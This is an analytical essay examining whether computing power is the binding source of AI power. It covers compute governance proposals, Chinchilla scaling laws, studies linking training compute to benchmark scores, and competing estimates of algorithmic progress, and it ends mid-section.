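# Is compute the binding source of AI power?

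## What the claim says: compute, power and binding constraints

Compute is the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI), meaning both the chips and the number of operations they perform. Engineers count these operations in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, gives a sense of the scale. It required developers to report the training of any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations, and any cluster of chips capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

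Arguments about who will hold power through AI often turn into arguments about compute. Some people want to spread compute widely as a check on a few very large companies, while others want to control it tightly so that nobody builds a system that is too dangerous. Both groups assume that whoever controls compute controls AI. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "controls AI" means and what else is needed to make AI.

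### What compute is for, and what else a developer needs

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text, images or other data and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the number of operations used in the run or runs that produce the finished model. Research compute is the number used in smaller-scale experiments, failed runs and tests of what researchers have built. Inference compute is the number used to run the finished model each time it produces an answer.

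Running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands. But a popular service runs many copies at once. Amazon's cloud division estimated that inference, or running trained models, made up 90% of its workload, and Google put inference at 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to today's split between training and inference.

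Chips are useless without other inputs. A developer also needs data to train on, algorithms (the design of the model and the method of training it), and researchers who can invent those algorithms and make them work. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a given amount of training compute yields. Some of the largest advances came from better algorithms. Sastry and colleagues point out that the researchers who invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had roughly as much data and compute as earlier researchers. A company that wants to earn money or influence from a model also needs customers. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the large technology firms, lists "the pathways to monetization" among the things those firms hold, along with compute, data and talent.

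That last observation makes the premise harder to test, because the companies at the frontier (the most capable models at a given date, and the developers who make them) tend to have plenty of every resource. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. Someone who knows only that the leaders own the most chips therefore cannot tell whether the chips put them ahead or were bought with revenue they earned because they were already ahead.

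### One premise, two programmes

Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), calls compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability" and ranks energy permits, chip packaging and export controls above every other lever in the competition over frontier AI. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares compute with oil and steel in earlier periods, as a resource that is scarce, concentrated, controllable and highly useful to economies and armies.

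The law professor Ellen P. Goodman makes the most direct case for spreading compute in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had promised to put "superintelligence" in everyone's hands. Goodman replies that the promise is empty while a few companies own the machines it must run on, and she calls control over compute "a tool of domination". Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, do not solve this, because running them at scale takes chips that most people would have to rent from the same few firms. Her remedies come from the regulation of telephone and cable networks: duties to serve all customers on equal terms, disclosure of who gets capacity and at what price, and a supply of public compute, perhaps with builders of data centres setting aside a portion for non-profits, schools and local governments. Some public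 provision already exists. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists European and American supercomputers open to researchers, and vouchers with which India subsidises access to commercial providers.

The controllers have worked out more of the engineering. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including the Berkeley statistician William Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed a "hardwired" pause that might last ten years. As Fithian and Holliday explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models well but are of no practical use for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states locate existing chips, track new ones, and ban training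 runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 2023 American reporting threshold. Eli Lifland makes a much milder proposal in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). Companies would report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving outside customers, and auditors would check the reports.

Both camps rely on the premise less heavily than their slogans suggest, since both also treat factors other than chips as important. The proposed treaty restricts algorithm research as well as chips. Members of the hardwired-pause group concede, in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, that the length of any pause would depend partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. On the other side, Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, asks for a public research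 commons with frontier-scale compute, top talent and access to the best existing models.

### Why compute became the favoured lever

Much of the policy interest goes back to a 2024 argument by Sastry and colleagues that four properties make compute unusually easy to govern. Both camps use this argument.

Compute is detectable because a large AI cluster fills a building and uses a lot of electricity. For example, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Compute is also excludable, since whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it, and compute that one user is using is unavailable to others. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and according to the United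 Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of advanced chips.

The paper rates the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same scale:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Researchers | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
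| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute differs most from algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

The ratings are persuasive, but the properties they describe may not last. Detectability depends on training happening in a few very large buildings. Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Templar project trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, using hardware from more than 70 contributors. The model came close to Meta's Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so the method is still far from the frontier.

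The more important limit is that the table doesn't compare how much each input contributes to what AI can do. Its four properties only affect whether a government could control compute. A city could find, lock and measure nearly all the office space that AI companies rent, but that wouldn't mean office space determines who leads in AI. A training method could also matter a great deal and be almost impossible to police.

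Sastry and colleagues know this and argue separately that compute is important. The compute behind notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Most of the growth therefore came from developers buying more chips. They bought more because performance rises fairly predictably with training compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. This is a good case that compute matters, though Sastry and colleagues add that compute alone does not determine capabilities.

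People who borrow the argument sometimes conflate its two halves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues for common ownership of compute, starts from the four properties and then says that organisations with the compute also set the agenda for what gets built. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites the same properties as the reason compute governance is powerful, and proposes a way of training on consumer hardware that would weaken such governance. Both conclusions may be right, but they need evidence about how AI is produced, which the properties of chips don't provide.

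### Necessary, sufficient and binding

"AI depends on compute" can mean several things, and an invented example shows the difference. Suppose two laboratories make progress by testing ideas, and each idea takes one experiment. Every month, Laboratory A has 100 ideas worth testing but only enough chips for 20 experiments, while Laboratory B has enough chips for 100 experiments but only 20 ideas worth testing. Both complete 20 tests a month. The table shows how many tests each would complete a month if one thing changed.

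| Change | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Twice the chips | 40 | 20 |
| Twice the ideas | 20 | 40 |
| Half the chips | 10 | 20 |
| Each experiment needs half as many chips | 40 | 20 |

Compute is necessary in both laboratories, because neither can complete a test without chips, but it is not sufficient in either. B owns five times as many chips as A and produces no more results. A developer's binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if increased, given how much the developer already has of the others. That input is compute for A and ideas for B.

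Both camps need compute to be the binding constraint, and the amounts matter for both. A public programme that gives chips to a laboratory like B wastes its money, and a regulator has to take away more than 80% of B's chips, not just half, before B slows down. The binding constraint can also change. If A gets five times its chips, it becomes limited by ideas instead. In the last row, A doubles its output without acquiring any chips, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to control AI by counting hardware.

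Real laboratories are less rigid than this. Researchers with few chips choose their experiments more carefully, and those with many can run more speculative ones, so compute binds to varying degrees. Still, the example clarifies Rostoum's claim, which is that frontier developers resemble A. IAPS supports the same view by noting that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and that no company working towards human-level AI has ever had "enough" compute. The spending ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. A sensible company divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each input brings roughly the same return. An expensive input that the company needs in large amounts will therefore dominate its spending, whether or not an extra dollar would do the most good there.

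### Three kinds of power

The phrase "controls AI" in the premise is also loose. It covers at least three abilities, and compute could be decisive for one but not the others.

One kind of AI power is the ability to build the world's most capable model. Only a developer's position relative to its rivals counts, so it can improve every year and still fall behind. Rostoum's claim about frontier capability concerns this kind of power.

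A different ability is reaching a particular level of capability, whether useful, such as translating medical records reliably, or dangerous, such as helping an amateur design a pathogen. That level stays the same when other developers move further ahead, so a developer who reaches it late still has the capability. The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level and a follower's model reaching it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely, for example by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A six-month lag is a serious handicap for a company whose customers want the best model available, but it gives a government that fears a specific capability only six months'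 notice before followers have it too. Some dangerous levels may also lie well below the frontier. The American order of 2023, for example, set its reporting limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general limit.

Another kind of power is influence over markets and states through AI that people use. It depends on inference compute, since serving millions of people takes thousands of chips even when the model is free, but also on customers, prices, and products people already use. Goodman's worry is mostly about this kind of power. A company with the second-best model and many customers could have far more of it than a laboratory with the best model and no customers.

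There are already signs that a lead in one of these abilities doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) compares China with a bloc of advanced economies that it calls the G7+, layer by layer. It rates the G7+ dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, and digital applications and services, but equal to China in AI models.

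## What additional training compute buys

The scaling laws that led developers to buy so many chips come from experiments on how well language models predict text. A developer can use them to forecast how well a model from a bigger training run will predict text, but explaining why a particular company has the best model requires much more than that forecast.

### From operations to better predictions

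Training improves a model's predictions of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss measures the remaining error as the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions.

A developer can spend training compute on a model with more weights (also called parameters) or on more text. Each token takes about six operations per weight, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust that weight. A run with N parameters and D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

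L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. A and B scale these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to the experiments.

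Making only the model larger soon stops helping, because the error due to limited data remains. Earlier researchers had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

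The table shows the formula's predictions for a developer who starts from Chinchilla and multiplies the compute by ten twice, splitting each increase evenly between parameters and text. It uses the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
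|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0546 | 0.0366 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.0752 | 0.0494 | 0.0324 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |

The original scaling law already implies diminishing returns. At a loss of 1.974, the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely ones. Ten times the compute reduces that number to 6.8, and no amount of compute would bring it below 6.2. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that can still be removed, and halving that removable loss takes about fifty times the compute.

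### What researchers have revised since 2022

Besiroglu and colleagues, then at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that the original fit was faulty. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the published constants less accurate still. Those constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. So the practical advice survived. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that the best ratio barely changes as compute grows, because α and β are nearly equal.

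The correction also removes almost all of an apparent difference in the best model size between two datasets. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that the best model for Gopher's compute budget had 40 billion parameters with one collection of text and 73 billion with another. The lower figure comes from the faulty fit, and the corrected constants raise it to about 72 billion.

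Developers have since deliberately moved away from the ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model. A company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, because every answer will then be cheaper. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in quality because their developers had different priorities.

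The formula is also less reliable for the largest runs, which matter most here. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the original experiments well, but that its predictions get worse as the target run gets larger relative to the runs used for fitting.

### From predictions to test scores

Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is what customers and governments care about. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared compute directly with test scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight models from a public leaderboard. They calculated training compute as 6ND and measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for guessing. For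 16 models they used outside estimates of size and training data, because developers of large closed models rarely publish these.

Their regression splits each score into five parts:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. The period effect captures methods that spread across the whole field. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, covers anything that makes one company's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute, including better data and stronger models used as teachers. The model effect is whatever remains. With a slope of 0.79, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, or a score of 90% to about 95%.

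Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among ten major developers. The headline result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation on two models, the top scorers of the first and last periods. These were Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues divided each model's score among the parts of the regression, and compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. By their figures, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two, enough to account for the whole improvement. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute.

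The compute figures behind this result are doubtful. The study estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts it at ten times GPT-4's compute, and figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* imply that GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5 would then have taken about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the study's estimate, and compute would account for about two-thirds of the improvement. An overestimate of this size would also explain why the regression rates GPT-4.5 as unusually inefficient.

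Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates and still found compute dominant. The top model in that analysis is DeepSeek V3, whose training compute they put at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The study seems to count all of V3's weights, though the model uses only a fraction of them for each token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. If that estimate is right, and the slope stays at 0.79, compute explains less than a third of the improvement from Llama 2 to V3.

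The slope may be too steep for the models trained with the most compute. Among major developers, ten times the compute added 1.10 to the log-odds for the half of models trained with less compute, but only 0.47 for the other half. More compute probably explains much of the frontier's progress up to early 2025, but an estimate of 80–90% is too precise and likely too high.

Away from the frontier, other factors matter much more:

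- Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last.
- Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score.
- Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

By the end of the period, the smallest major-developer model that could score 15% took about 50 times less compute to train than at the start. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. A developer aiming for a fixed, modest score can therefore substitute skill for compute to a degree that one trying to stay in first place probably can't.

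### Are the returns falling?

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) argues that the gains from scale are nearly exhausted. He took the scaling exponent α from Hoffmann and colleagues and drew an S-shaped curve anchored on two models' MMLU-Pro scores. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points to the MMLU-Pro score at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

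Some of this flattening is unavoidable, because a model that scores 90% has only ten points left to gain. On the log-odds scale, going from 90% to 95% is about as large a gain as going from 50% to 69%. Shukla's curve is also built to level off near 95%. A plateau in MMLU-Pro scores could just mean that the test has become too easy.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a better check because it combines many benchmarks into one score per model and can keep rising after individual benchmarks reach their maximum. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The website Globaia, using Epoch's data, gives a later figure of 174.

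Hard individual tests show the same thing. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and its Claude Fable 5 later scored 88% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). OpenAI claims 98% for GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra*). Programming scores were still rising in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 was reported to score 69.9% on a test where Fable 5.1 had scored 56.3% (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). But test scores overstate how useful these models are at work. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

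Capabilities kept improving in 2025, but developers also changed their methods, so the improvement doesn't show that each extra unit of training compute still helps as much as before. Shukla himself expected further gains from better methods, including "making models think". Epoch AI's figures fit this view. Models that don't reason at length before answering have improved by only 6 points a year, less than half the pace of the frontier.

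GPT-4.5 comes closest to a test of scale alone. Using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, tmychow estimated how scores rise with compute and found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected for its size, or better. But scaling was an expensive way to improve. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

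### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pre-training. They then use post-training to shape its behaviour and, increasingly, to teach it to solve problems. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. From about September 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

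Before then, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the change with rough costs. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, it could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and no extra post-training, cutting the total cost roughly tenfold.

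Epoch AI thinks this is why GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks despite using less training compute. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, more high-quality problems to train on and more time, while competitors were already ahead in coding.

OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, even though the final run was smaller. Its projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. In the earlier example of two laboratories, OpenAI looks more like the one with plenty of ideas and too few chips to test them. Extra chips were still valuable, but their best use had moved from the final run to experiments.

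The saving was also partly a one-off. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and further increases would then require much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which is consistent with that prediction but doesn't confirm it.

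Reasoning also moves spending into inference, because longer reasoning takes more operations per answer. The same trained model can score higher if the user pays for it to work longer, so a score no longer reflects training alone. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra at a named reasoning setting with Fable 5.2 at its maximum. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on the same test at less than a third of the cost.

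### When the biggest run doesn't produce the best model

Like GPT-4.5, other large models have performed worse than smaller ones. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, cost around $500 million to train. Epoch AI thinks both models are probably inefficient for their size. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, also very large, didn't clearly beat the best models from competing laboratories.

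In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Among developers who can all afford very large runs, the size of the final run is a poor guide to who leads. Comparing xAI, Meta and OpenAI gives much less evidence about a developer with a tenth of the others' total compute, since all three had enough to experiment on a large scale.

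### The missing figures for 2026

No reliable public estimate of training compute appears to exist for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Nobody outside the companies can therefore repeat the analysis by Mertens and colleagues for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, or work out how many ECI points a tenfold increase in training compute now adds. As a partial substitute, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates are company totals, so they don't show how much compute went into a particular model.

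Even with full disclosure, training compute would be hard to define. Epoch AI points out that a developer can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. Whether to count the large model's training compute toward the smaller model's total is a matter of choice, and that choice could change the total by a large factor.

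## How much better algorithms reduce the compute needed

A developer that can't buy more chips can look for a training method that needs fewer operations. Owning chips would matter less each year if every developer could get these savings. That depends on whether a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, a question most estimates leave out.

### The compute-equivalent gain

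The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Most researchers treat it as a single number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines it as a function of the size of the training run. If training a model with an old method, A, takes C operations, a new method, A′, reaches the same performance with C/f(C) operations, where f(C) is the gain.

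In an invented example, let f(C) = (C/10¹⁶)^0.25:

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Gain | Compute with the new method (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| 10²⁰ | 10 | 10¹⁹ |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 10²² |

If a small laboratory has 10¹⁹ FLOP and a large one has 10²², the large one has 1,000 times as much compute. Once both adopt the new method, the small laboratory performs as if it had 10²⁰ FLOP and the old method, and the large one as if it had 10²⁴. Measured this way, the gap between them grows from 1,000 to 10,000, even though both have improved and neither kept anything secret. The gap grows because the gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it increases with the size of the training run, as in the table. A scale-invariant gain, such as 10 at every size, would have left the gap at 1,000.

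### How fast methods have improved

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. The estimate uses the results of 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard tests of text prediction. Ho and colleagues adapted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss so that a model published a year later behaves as if it had more parameters and more text than it really has. They then calculated the halving time from the growth rates that best fit the data.

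At that rate, methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, though Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called this often-cited figure a naive extrapolation, and they observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also warned that some innovations might only work well at certain scales. Over the same years, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold, and Ho and colleagues credit that growth with 60–95% of the improvement in performance.

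Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead of loss. They scored models on 38 benchmarks with the method behind the ECI, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since models in one family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

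The estimate of 6 times a year depends heavily on which models are used. The original Llama family alone gives 5 times a year and Llama 2 gives 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Their full range is 1 to 50. They also had to assume that k stays the same as methods improve, which rules out scale-dependent gains. They acknowledge this and say they had too little data to test the assumption.

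The highest estimates appear in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. The paper takes models of roughly equal capability, plots their training compute against their release dates and measures the slope. Despite the title, the median slope is a 16-fold reduction per year, and the author's overall guess for the coming year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

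Slopes of this kind can be far off when only a few models have similar scores. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Starting a trend line from an inefficient model makes later progress look faster than it was. In the discussion under the MIRI post, the author agrees that starting from models like Grok is a weakness, but says that capability levels without such models still give gains of 17 to 26 times a year.

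The estimated rate of progress also depends on the accuracy level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while over the same years the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 |
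| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up to a fixed capability | 16 | 2–200 (for its overall guess of 20) |
| Epoch AI's own guess | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

The estimates disagree partly because of real uncertainty and partly because they measure different things. Benchmark scores capture some of the improvement in post-training, which the 2024 study deliberately left out. They may also overstate how good newer models are, because developers increasingly train for the tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even the agreement among three well-known estimates of 3 to 4 times a year is a coincidence, because two concern the cost of training and the third concerns the cost of running a model.

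The most serious criticism applies to nearly all of these estimates. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that the 2024 study assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at a given date. In practice, a laboratory tests its methods in small runs before deciding how big the main run should be, and one with unusually good methods might use less data because it is already ahead. The study would then underestimate how useful data is and attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the error is in the opposite direction.

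Whitfill finds some evidence that the estimate is too high. β, the loss formula's exponent for text, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study. The study divides by β to calculate the rate of progress, so that rate could be nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would cut a gain of 2.8 times a year to about 1.12 times. Whitfill offers the factor of nine only as a rough first estimate, and the original researchers attribute the low β to the size of the models in their data. Still, in a simulation where methods really improved by 45% a year, moderate selection produced estimates ranging from 16.5% to 93%.

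I would not put much weight on any single rate. Yet

 direct comparisons also point to substantial progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which Epoch AI translates into a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

### One switch behind most of the gain

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain piece by piece.

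In an ablation, a researcher swaps out one component of a model and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. One set of ablations used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Normalising the numbers inside the model before each layer's calculation, instead of after it, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better rule for adjusting the weights cut it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the step that lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships) by 1.17. Different schedules for the size of each adjustment made less than 5% difference.

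The combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. The baseline was an LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains since then, including the switch to the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement. When the researchers compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM directly, they measured a 7.9-fold improvement. They explain the difference by saying that components work as a set, so an old part hurts performance more in a modern model than in the model it came from. Adding generous published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

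They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. In each case the removable loss fell in proportion to C raised to a negative power:

| Design | Exponent | Removable loss eliminated by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

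The Transformer improves more than the LSTM with each increase in compute, so its advantage grows as compute increases. The components added since 2017 barely change the scaling exponent, so their benefit is about the same at every size tested.

A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between parameters and training text. The older advice to put most extra compute into larger models wasted little in small training runs but more and more as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain algebraically as 3.7, using the original Chinchilla constants. The same calculation gives about 2.4 with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected.

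Extending the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives these totals. Because gains multiply, the shares use logarithms:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

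The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed total is about a seventh of 22,000, and some of the difference could come from better data, which the reconstruction leaves out. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

This could explain how earlier studies found such steady progress. The compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown every year even if nobody had invented anything else. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the resulting mistake as confusing one method's continued improvement with a stream of new methods. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger Transformers using a mixture of experts (a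 design that activates only part of the model for each token) improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary Transformers.

### Who benefits from a better method

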